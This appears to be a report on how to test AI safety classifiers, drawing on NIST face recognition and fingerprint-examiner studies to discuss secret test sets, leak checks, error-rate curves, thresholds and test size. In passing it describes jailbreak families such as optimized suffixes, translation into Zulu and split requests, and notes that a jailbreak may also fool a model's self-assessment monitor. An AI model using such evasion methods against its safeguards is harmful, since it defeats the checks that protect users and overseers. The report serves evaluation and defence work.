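Running a copy of the system comes closest to NIST's procedure for testing face recognition. Testers can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed two of these in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For a closed system, the company would have to hand over both the model and its filter. Face recognition vendors accept a similar arrangement. Under the 2021 agreement, NIST must protect their software as a trade secret,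 use it only for the test, and get permission before passing it to anyone else. A leaked frontier AI model would do more damage than leaked face recognition software, because whoever obtained the model could run it without the filter.

CAISI has also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Even with early access, whether the prompts stay secret depends on whose machines run the model and who can read the records.

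A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that shields the program and data inside it, even from the computer's owner. The developer would load the model and its filter in encrypted form, and the evaluator would load the prompts. The enclave would then release only what the two had agreed on, such as the number of harmful requests that got through. The hardware can also sign a record of the program it has loaded, so that each side can check that the other has not changed it. The model's answers also have to be checked for harm, either by a judge model inside the enclave or by the evaluator. The developer may object to letting the evaluator see the answers.

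Government evaluators have begun to study this kind of testing. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for secure computing between organizations, according to NIST's *Announcement*. ExecutiveGov dates the partnership to March 2026 and explains in *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* that it includes OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyze a dataset without seeing it or obtaining a copy. A filter test must keep the model from the evaluator and the prompts from the developer. The agreement is for research into methods, so it isn't evidence that such a test already works on a large commercial system.

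A no-logging contract is the easiest remedy and needs no new technology, but it can change the system under test. Some safeguards analyze a whole conversation, or everything an account has done, which requires records. If the developer turns off record-keeping for the tester, it may also turn off part of the safeguard.

The evaluator can at least check for leaks. It writes 1,000 prompts, splits them in half at random and sends only one half. Some months later it sends both halves. If the filter now blocks 98% of the previously sent prompts and 88% of the new ones, the developer has very likely learned from the first test, even if the contract forbids it.

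Using each test item only once makes such leaks harmless, but it requires many more items. An evaluator that tests five developers three times a year, with 500 items per test, would need 7,500 items a year, or 1,500 if it sent the same items to all five on the same day. Scores from different sets of items are also harder to compare. If a filter's true miss rate stays at 10%, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 500 has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 8% between versions could easily be luck. A developer can still test many variants and report only the best result. If it tests 20 variants, each with a true miss rate of 10%, on 20 different sets, the best score will be about 7.5%.

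A test item that is used only once may still not be new, because its writer may have copied an old jailbreak that the developer has already trained on. Evaluators can address this by having items written after the developer has frozen the filter. But some writers are better attackers than others, so a filter may seem to improve from one year to the next because the second year's writers were weaker. The evaluator can check by running both years' items through an older filter that it keeps unchanged on its own machines. If that filter misses far fewer of the new items, they are probably easier.

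For closed systems, the most practical choice at present is for the evaluator to write new test items and use them only once, because this requires neither special hardware nor the developer's trust. The evaluator should also publish how many versions it tested and every score, as NIST does.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that applies sequestered testing to AI models (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival. NIST publishes the scores under each model's name, with measures of uncertainty. It promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

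The program began with three tasks for models that handle both images and text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognizing public safety events in images. None of these tasks tests a safeguard. At launch, NIST had results from only one model. It hopes to reach hundreds of tests, but it warns that a model's score on the current tasks does not predict how it will do on others.

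AITE could in principle include a test of safeguards. An outside body could act as data provider and contribute a set of harmful and harmless prompts, which NIST would keep from developers. The developer would still have to submit its filter. This is easier if the filter is a classifier that only reads text, because, unlike a probe, it can run by itself on someone else's machine. Some prompts about weapons might also need stronger protection than AITE offers.

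### Checking a test that nobody else can see

Keeping test data secret also hides the evaluator's mistakes. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, call NIST's data first-rate but object that independent experts cannot check it for faults. The public has to trust NIST's figures because of its reputation, without the review that other scientific results receive.

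NIST's data have had faults. In the 2018 search test, which used one recent photograph for each of 12 million people, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to put the right person among its 50 best candidates in 0.25% of searches. Staff who examined these misses found side views, pictures with no face and clerical errors about identity. Without these, the miss rate was 0.08%, so about two-thirds of the apparent misses came from the data rather than the algorithm. The one-to-one tests had a similar problem. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, report that NIST replaced the police photographs it had used from February 2017 to January 2019, partly because the new set had far more reliable identity labels. Miss rates were substantially lower with the new set, so the earlier reports had understated the software's accuracy.

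NIST found and disclosed these faults itself. Outsiders could not have found them, and for two years anyone who relied on the one-to-one figures was using rates that were too high. Wrong labels raise every vendor's miss rate, so a buyer who only wants to know which product is best may still choose correctly. But a regulator that requires a miss rate below some limit could fail a product that meets it.

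Knott and colleagues propose testing on public data. Their program takes a list of names, searches the web for recently published photographs of each person, and sends pairs of faces to several commercial services, which score how likely the two are to be the same person. Many of the photographs show somebody else. To sort them, the program finds the largest group of pictures that match one another, assumes they show the named person, and settles disagreements between the services by majority vote. It then calculates each service's error rates from the sorted pictures.

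The researchers tried this on five services, with one list of celebrities and another of Olympic athletes. They also spent 200 hours labeling the photographs by hand. The automatic labels matched the hand labels for about 99.5% of the celebrity pictures and 97.8% of the athlete pictures. The error rates came out slightly too low, partly because the program discards names it cannot sort out. The method is also unsuitable for hard cases such as identical twins or people in surgical masks, because the sorting depends on services that recognize faces accurately and give matching and non-matching pairs very different scores. Recent pictures are unlikely to be in a service's training data, but older pictures of the same famous people may be.

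Public test data also become obsolete. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) built a test from public photographs of 80 celebrities and expected it to become obsolete because any company could add the source pictures to its training data. Companies can also make testing harder. Raji and colleagues note that the face recognition company Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after an earlier public audit included its product.

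Testing on recent material carries over well to AI filters, since a tester can collect jailbreaks that appeared after the filter's release. Sorting the data by majority vote does not carry over well, because it works for faces only when the services are nearly always right, and attackers design jailbreaks to make filters wrong. If a jailbreak fooled all five filters in a test, it would be labeled harmless, and the test would record no miss.

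A better answer for filters is to let a few outside specialists check the secret set. They could read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share of labels they disputed. If they read 300 items and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels were wrong. The evaluator could also publish items it no longer used, except those that would help someone cause harm.

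### Photographs used without consent

NIST's face tests have used visa, border and arrest photographs, as well as images of child exploitation. The people pictured did not volunteer to help test commercial software. NIST's research protections office reviewed the one-to-one project and decided that it was not human subjects research under federal rules. That decision settles which rules apply, but people can still object on moral grounds that nobody asked those pictured for permission.

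Sequestering the pictures does reduce one risk that public datasets carry, because vendors never receive copies. Raji and colleagues cite IBM's Diversity in Faces, which drew on photographs that Flickr users had uploaded under licenses allowing reuse. Neither the users nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs' use in a face recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues also lacked consent for their own celebrity test, and they admit that they had no practical way to ask the celebrities. Letting people opt out later would help only those who found out, and each removal would change the test.

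Consent is less of a problem for harmful prompts, since an evaluator can pay people to write them. It matters more for measuring false positives, which is best done with real conversations, and these may contain medical questions or other private details. An evaluator could ask users for permission, but those who agree may talk about different things from those who refuse. It could instead tell the developer which conversations to sample and supervise the count of false positives on the developer's own machines, so the conversations never leave them. The developer would then have access to the test data, but this matters less for ordinary traffic than for a fixed set of jailbreaks. If the evaluator chooses next month's traffic, the developer cannot tune the filter to those conversations, because nobody has written them yet.

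## Reporting both errors at a stated threshold

Even when an evaluator has good secret data, developers can improve their results by changing how much they block if the evaluator publishes only one error rate. Blocking more of everything lowers the miss rate, and blocking less lowers the false positive rate. Biometric testers avoid this problem by fixing one error rate at a stated value and reporting the other.

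### Error rates as functions of the threshold

For one-to-one matchers, testers call the two errors the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose a matcher accepts every pair of samples that scores t or more. Then:

- FMR(t) = (different-person comparisons scoring t or more) ÷ (all different-person comparisons)
- FNMR(t) = (same-person comparisons scoring below t) ÷ (all same-person comparisons)

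The same formulas work for a safeguard classifier, with legitimate uses in place of different-person comparisons and harmful uses in place of same-person comparisons.

Neither formula depends on how common impostors or attackers are. An evaluator can therefore measure the two rates on separate sets of any size, without knowing how much misuse a service attracts. But it has to state the unit in which it counted errors. In a 2020 supplement to their report on database searches, Grother and colleagues considered a threshold at which one search in 400 wrongly returned somebody. Because each search covered 26.1 million photographs, that threshold allowed only about one false match in 10 billion comparisons. Developers of AI filters can similarly count errors per exchange, per conversation or per user. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges, and its errors are independent, someone who has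 50 legitimate exchanges in a day has about a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal.

### Drawing and reading a DET curve

Suppose a filter's scores for legitimate prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, its scores for harmful prompts follow one with a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Four thresholds would give these error rates:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate |
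|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 61% |

A detection error tradeoff (DET) curve plots such pairs for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical. Martin, Doddington and colleagues introduced it in 1997 in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, for tests of speaker and language recognition. The traditional alternative, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate on ordinary scales, which crowds the curves of good systems into one corner. On an axis 10 centimeters long, false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% are less than a millimeter apart, although the second means ten times as many refused customers.

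Martin and colleagues therefore stretched both axes by plotting each error rate at its normal deviate, the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a normal distribution lies. A rate of 5% sits at −1.64, 1% at −2.33 and 0.1% at −3.09, so 0.1% and 1% are slightly farther apart on the axes than 1% and 5%.

The stretching also straightens the curve. In the example above, a threshold t puts the false positive rate at −t and the miss rate at t − 3. The two positions add up to −3 at every threshold, so the points lie on a straight line. A filter that separated the two kinds of prompt better would have a line closer to the lower left corner. Different spreads in the two sets of scores would change the slope, and scores that weren't normally distributed would bend the line. Martin and colleagues found that speech systems usually gave nearly straight lines over much of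 their range.

NIST's face search report plots miss rates against false positive rates on logarithmic axes, which spread out small error rates. To read a result from the plot, a tester chooses a false positive rate, goes up to the curve and then across to the miss rate. To calculate the result for a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the tester finds the score that only one in 1,000 searches for unenrolled people reaches, then counts how many searches for enrolled people fall below it. Each product gets its own threshold, so vendors can use different scales.

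By early 2020 the best algorithms put the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. With the threshold set to allow one false positive per 1,000 searches, the two best missed the right person in 4% to 7% of searches, and all the others that Grother and colleagues plotted missed more than 10%. The miss rate for NEC's algorithm stayed fairly flat until false positives fell to about one in 400 searches, and then climbed steeply. Beyond that point, the lowest scores for the right person overlapped with the highest scores for apparent strangers, some of whom were the same person enrolled twice under different names. A buyer who knew only the miss rates before the climb would have badly underestimated how many more matches a stricter threshold would miss.

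The threshold can also change which product is best. In the 2018 test on 1.6 million people, Grother and colleagues found that an algorithm from Microsoft had the lowest miss rate when the operator looked only at the top-ranked face, but one from Yitu had the lowest miss rate when the threshold was set to give one false positive per 1,000 searches.

Vendors now advertise both error rates together. According to Biometric Update, Idemia announced a miss rate of 0.03% at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower in a NIST search test of index fingerprints. To get that performance, a buyer also has to know which threshold produces it. NIST's report on a Neurotechnology fingerprint matcher includes a threshold calibration table as well as DET plots.

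A developer could draw the same curve for a safeguard classifier, but it would cover only the attacks in the test set. An attacker who studies the classifier can do much better than those attacks did.

### What "99% accurate" hides

Accuracy is the share of test items a filter classifies correctly. If a share h of the items is harmful, accuracy equals (1 − h) × (1 − false positive rate) + h × (1 − miss rate), so it depends on the mix of items as well as on the filter. On a service where 100 of every 10 million conversations are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate, while one that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest is 99% accurate.

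Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the help of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gave its accuracy as 96%. Anthropic's own account is more informative because it reports harmless and harmful exchanges separately. On synthetic test exchanges, the classifier was right about all the harmless ones and almost 95% of the harmful ones. The overall figure is close to 95% because most of the test exchanges were harmful. The rounded figures imply that between a tenth and a third were harmless. On real traffic, which is nearly all harmless, a classifier with the same error rates would be almost 100% accurate.

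Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It also equals the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where a commercial filter has to operate, gets only a hundredth of the weight. A detector that caught no attacks at false positive rates below 1% and every attack at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99. The filter in the table of thresholds has an AUROC of 0.98 but misses 61% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

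Face recognition researchers had a similar habit. Grother and colleagues criticized a popular public benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, for using what is essentially an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. They called this an easy task because it allows very high false match rates. At its equal error rate of 6.7%, the example filter would refuse about one legitimate request in 15, which few companies would accept.

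### Ten million conversations a day

The false positive rate matters a great deal for safeguard classifiers because misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 10 |
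| Legitimate conversations flagged | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 57 |
| Reviewers needed, at three minutes a flag | about 630 | about 31 |

Even at the lower rate, almost every flag is a mistake. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

The two columns describe different filters, because a company can't get from the first column's results to the second's just by raising the threshold. Raising the example filter's threshold enough to cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% also cuts the share of attacks it catches from 75% to 39%. A regulator that reads about a large drop in false refusals should ask for the miss rate at the new threshold.

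A two-stage design like Anthropic's makes the higher rate more tolerable, because a stronger classifier checks the first one's flags. If the second classifier cleared 99% of the 100,000 false flags, 1,000 people would still get a wrongful refusal. It would also clear some of the 90 real cases. The figures to report are those for the whole system, since that is what both users and attackers face.

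During the months when Anthropic's filters were off for contractors, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin. A later check flagged 1,197 transcripts. After Anthropic set aside traffic from its staff and red-teamers, 62 remained, or roughly one for every two million exchanges. Reviewers found none of the 62 clearly concerning. This is reassuring, but a check that flags so little may also miss a lot, and nobody can calculate its miss rate from the flags alone.

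### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

A developer that promises a 5% false positive rate usually sets the threshold by running the filter on a sample of harmless prompts and choosing the score that 5% of them exceed. The promise then holds only for prompts like those in the sample. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the sample differs from real traffic.

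They tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious, and flags unusual patterns.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model, with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs associated with refusal.
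- A linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses.

As a baseline, they added a filter that reads only the text and measures its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. They ran all five with four open models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks came from twelve families. Some added a string of optimized characters to a harmful request, and others translated the request into Zulu, split it into innocent-looking parts, wrapped it in persuasive language or used another language model to refine it.

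The researchers set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false positives. They then ran the detectors on benign prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, 500 from each of two collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. On each collection, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK's rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

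A threshold based on only 200 prompts will be somewhat off by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that this would rarely push the false positive rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher. They also tried equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, which gave MTK a lower false positive rate than the Dolly sample did. So the high rates came from the kind of prompt rather than the small sample size. For MTK and the probe, this happened partly because their benign reference prompts also included Dolly prompts, so the detectors gave that kind of prompt unusually low scores.

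When the researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the false positive rates dropped to roughly 5%, but the detectors caught far fewer attacks. With Llama-2, the share of attacks MTK caught, averaged across the families, fell from 96.5% to 57%. The table gives MTK's results for all four models.

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, threshold from curated prompts | Attacks caught, threshold from real users' prompts (5% target) | Attacks caught, same method (1% target) | AUROC |
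|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.96 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.94 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.91 |

At the 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any model, even though the AUROC figures look excellent in every row.

Results on some individual families were even worse than the averages across families. One family, SAA, adds an optimized suffix to the request. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 on this family but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% target. The original SAA prompts all contained the same request, so the researchers built 850 new ones with varied requests. MTK caught 0.7% of those, compared with 96.9% without the suffix. The plain perplexity filter, whose average AUROC across the twelve families was below 0.6, caught all the original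 SAA prompts with three of the four models, even at the 1% target.

With Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A regulator given only one of these points would judge the detector very differently depending on which one it was, so there is good reason to ask for the curve around the operating point as well.

Training data also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones, its detection of SAA with Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered the average on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and also reduced SAA detection. A developer that updates its filter after one publicized jailbreak should therefore retest it on all the other attack families.

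MTK's developers released it with a particular random seed for each model. The seed determines, among other things, which reference prompts the detector uses. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the released seeds with about 50 alternatives. The released seed had the second-highest average AUROC for Llama-2 and the highest for the other three models. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but an outsider who reran the method with a new seed should expect a lower score.

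All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the filters on today's leading systems. Those filters have far more training data, and their developers can set thresholds using real traffic. For some models, the researchers also used their own adapted versions of two detectors, and the attackers did not try to adapt to the detectors. The study counts attack prompts caught rather than harm prevented, and many of those prompts might not have produced dangerous answers.

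The problem with thresholds does carry over, because it would affect any filter whose developer sets the threshold on one population of prompts and uses it on another. For example, Anthropic set its 2026 probe's threshold on public ChatGPT conversations, and the probe might refuse a larger or smaller share of Claude's traffic at that threshold. A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran for its final system, is an easy way to check.

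### Anthropic's self-assessment figures

Even when the false positive rate is stated, a detection rate is only as reliable as the standard used to decide which conversations were harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment, in which Claude Fable 5 assesses its own conversations, against a stronger prompted classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

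Anthropic's 78% is the share of the stronger classifier's flags that self-assessment, the cheaper method, reproduces. The share of all misuse that self-assessment catches could be different. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and no harmless ones. Self-assessment then catches 624 of those 800. It might catch none or all of the other 200, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The lower half of that range is more likely if both methods tend to miss the same conversations.

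The 1% false positive rate, by contrast, may well be too high, because the comparison counts real misuse as a false positive if self-assessment flags it and the stronger classifier misses it. Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. To tell correct results from errors, people would have to review a random sample of the conversations on which the two methods disagree, and another sample of those that neither flagged.

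O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, also objects that a jailbreak that persuades Claude to help may persuade it that nothing is wrong, whereas a separate classifier is at least isolated from whatever convinced Claude. If so, the 22% that self-assessment missed could include a disproportionate share of successful attacks, which matter most. The high detection rate for high-priority conversations is some evidence against this, but a conversation can be high-priority even if Claude refused to help.

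Anthropic could test the objection with data it already collects. Each assessment records whether Claude refused, so the company could check a sample by hand and then report separate detection rates for conversations in which Claude refused and those in which it helped. A much lower rate when Claude helped would support O'Shei's objection. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as one layer among several, and O'Shei also expects companies to combine it with controls that the model can't get around by arguing.

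### How many test items are enough

Small tests often produce no errors. If a filter's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without an error, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of 3. Slides from NIST (2015) trace the rule to statistical work that includes a 1983 medical journal article on what doctors can conclude when none of their patients has had a complication.

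When errors do occur, biometric testers use the rule of 30: with at least 30 errors, they can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. The standard deviation of a count of 30 is about √30, or 5.5, and a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either way, which is about 9, or 30% of 30. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC (2006), covers both rules in an annex on test size. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, applies the rule of 3 to both kinds of error in its certification rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019).

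| True error rate | Trials without an error needed to show that the rate is no higher | Trials needed to expect 30 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 60,000 |

Realistic attacks are much scarcer than legitimate conversations, so miss rates will nearly always have wider margins of error than false positive rates. A regulator should ask for the number of trials and errors used to calculate each rate.

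Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged none of the harmless exchanges in its test, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. If the test had 100 harmless exchanges, the true false positive rate on such exchanges could be as high as 3%. The *Beyond AUROC* results at the 1% target also have wide margins of error. With about 500 benign prompts, a rate of 1% means only five false positives, and the measured rates of 0.4% to 2% correspond to between two and ten.

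Both rules assume independent trials, but jailbreak trials often aren't independent, because testers combine a few templates with many requests. Suppose a test has 3,000 prompts made from 100 templates with 30 requests each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, each template's 30 prompts provide about as much information as 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5), or 1.9, independent ones. The test is then equivalent to about 194 independent trials. If the classifier missed nothing, the tester could conclude only that its miss rate is below about 1.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. Biometric testers have the same problem when they compare many samples from the same few people. One remedy is bootstrapping, which recalculates the error rate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. For jailbreaks,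 the tester should resample whole templates rather than single prompts.

### When the service only blocks or allows

NIST can draw a DET curve because the software it tests returns a score. An outside tester of an AI service usually sees only an answer or a refusal. In speech tests, each system had to give a similar yes-or-no decision along with its score, and Martin and colleagues marked the decisions as a single point on the curve. An evaluator of a hosted filter can measure that point without the rest of the curve by measuring both error rates.

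The evaluator should send harmful and legitimate prompts over the same days, since the company might change the threshold between two separate tests. It should use different accounts for the two kinds of prompt, because some safeguards become stricter with a user who has made suspicious requests. It also has to decide in advance what counts as a block, because some filters stop an answer halfway, when the text already delivered may be harmful.

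*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* shows how an outsider can run the half of such a test that uses legitimate requests. It put harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, to Claude Fable 5 and counted refusals by subject, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a control. If the control answers a question that Fable 5 refuses, the cause is more likely to be Fable 5's safeguards than the testing software. According to the study, Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. An evaluator can watch for such changes by sending the same few hundred prompts every week. Like Dolly, MMLU is a curated set, so the refusal rate for real users could be quite different.

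A single point per filter allows only limited comparisons. If filter A has lower rates of both errors than filter B, A is better at their current settings. If A refuses 1% of legitimate prompts and misses 10% of attacks, while B refuses 0.1% and misses 20%, the evaluator can't tell which would be better at the same false positive rate. The evaluator could assume normally distributed scores and draw a straight DET line through each point, which would favor B. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that this kind of assumption predicted much higher detection rates than they measured for several attack families, so that ranking could easily be wrong.

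The developer can solve the problem by giving the evaluator the scores, or by letting it run the same prompts at three or four thresholds on a private copy of the service. Some filters have no usable score. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, points out that a language model asked for a verdict often returns only a label, and that its stated confidence may not match how often it is right. He suggests feeding the verdict into a simple statistical model that turns it into a probability. But with a single yes-or-no verdict as input, such a model can produce only two values, so the developer would have to add other information, such as a priority score, to get a useful curve.

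## Deciding what counts as an error

NIST can count a face matcher's mistakes because, clerical errors aside, two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Deciding whether a request to an AI system is harmful takes judgment, and two careful people can disagree even when they know the same facts. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that NIST could repeat with language models the success it has had with faces. On this view, a safeguard classifier's miss rate measures only how often it disagrees with whoever labeled the test.

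### The same question from two people

A vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask an AI system which mutations help a flu virus escape the antibodies people already have. The researcher needs the answer to update a vaccine, and the attacker could use it to make an outbreak worse. If both type the same words, a filter that reads only those words must treat them alike. A test that includes the question twice, labeled legitimate for the researcher and harmful for the attacker, will record one error whether the filter blocks the question or allows it.

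An evaluator can avoid this by labeling each request according to whether the policy restricts the information, whoever asks for it. A filter can be right or wrong about that. But a developer could then lower the filter's false positive rate by widening the policy. If the policy restricts all questions about viral mutations, refusing the vaccine researcher no longer counts as a false positive, although the researcher still gets no answer. A regulator therefore needs to know both the filter's error rates under the policy and how many legitimate users the policy blocks.

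Some prompts will remain in dispute. Suppose several experts independently label 1,000 prompts. They agree that 400 are harmful and 450 are harmless, and they split on 150. The filter blocks 360 of the harmful prompts, 9 of the harmless ones and 90 of the disputed ones. Where the experts agree, it misses 10% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The miss rate rises to 18% if all the disputed prompts are harmful, and the false positive rate rises to 16.5% if they are all harmless. Leaving out the disputed prompts may make the filter look better than it is, so the report should include the results for them too.

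### Fingerprint examiners

Latent print examination, a branch of biometrics, also relies heavily on judgment. A latent print is a mark that a finger leaves by accident, often at a crime scene, and it may be smudged, partial or distorted. Software can search a database for similar prints, but a human examiner decides whether any of them match. The examiner first judges whether the latent print has enough detail to use. If it does, the examiner compares it with a print from a known person and reports an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result. There is no numerical standard for how much detail is enough.

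After the FBI misidentified a latent print in the 2004 Madrid bombing case, a review committee recommended testing examiners. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test. It was a "black-box" study, which recorded the examiners' answers but not their reasoning. Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, and the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. To make the pairs from different fingers difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike.

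The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did this at least once. No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner working independently would have caught all six.

Examiners disagreed much more about whether they could reach a conclusion. All of them identified the match in only 10% of same-finger pairs, all declined to decide in another 38%, and they gave different answers on the rest. The researchers could check an identification against the facts, but they could check a judgment that the evidence was insufficient only by seeing whether other examiners agreed.

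Examiners did not always agree with themselves either. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changed answers became inconclusive, and much of the variation came from borderline pairs. Nobody repeated a false identification, but examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, so having the same person look again is a weak safeguard against that error.

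*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a follow-up that tested 156 examiners in 2022. Of their responses to different-finger pairs, 0.2% were false identifications, and one examiner made most of them. Of their responses to same-finger pairs, 4.2% were wrong exclusions, compared with 5.3% in the first study when calculated the same way. The two studies used different prints, so this is weak evidence of improvement. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the follow-up's 150 latent prints came from only 23 people, so the set was less varied than the 14,224 responses might suggest.

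### How to count "inconclusive"

The 2011 study included inconclusive answers in the total number of comparisons but did not count them as errors. An examiner who called every pair inconclusive would have had an error rate of zero. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculated the error rates in several ways.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate | Miss rate |
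|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not errors (as published) | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Left out altogether | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Partly counted as failures | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| All counted as errors | 21% | 55% |

The third row is Luby and Kadane's own proposal. If every examiner calls the same few pairs inconclusive, the prints are probably poor, but if a few examiners call nearly everything inconclusive, the cause is more likely to be those examiners. Luby and Kadane estimate how much of the variation comes from examiners and count that share of the inconclusive answers as failures. For different-finger pairs that share was 20%, and counting it raised the rate from 0.1% to 4.2%.

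Examiners may use inconclusive answers to avoid risk. Undark (2026) described a program in Houston that slipped test items into firearms examiners' ordinary work. When examiners recognized a test item, they appeared to call a higher percentage inconclusive. Unanswered items can also affect the error rate. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, reanalyzed a study of palm prints and found that an error rate reported as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% when adjusted for missing responses. It could exceed 28% if inconclusive answers also counted as missing.

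Biedermann, in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, objects to treating these answers even as potential errors. He argues that an inconclusive answer is an abstention, and that calling it an error assumes the examiner should have said something else. Laboratory rules can also require an inconclusive answer. Luby and Kadane note that the FBI does not let its firearms examiners exclude a match on a bullet's individual marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model. Under that rule, even a skilled examiner has to answer "inconclusive" in many tests.

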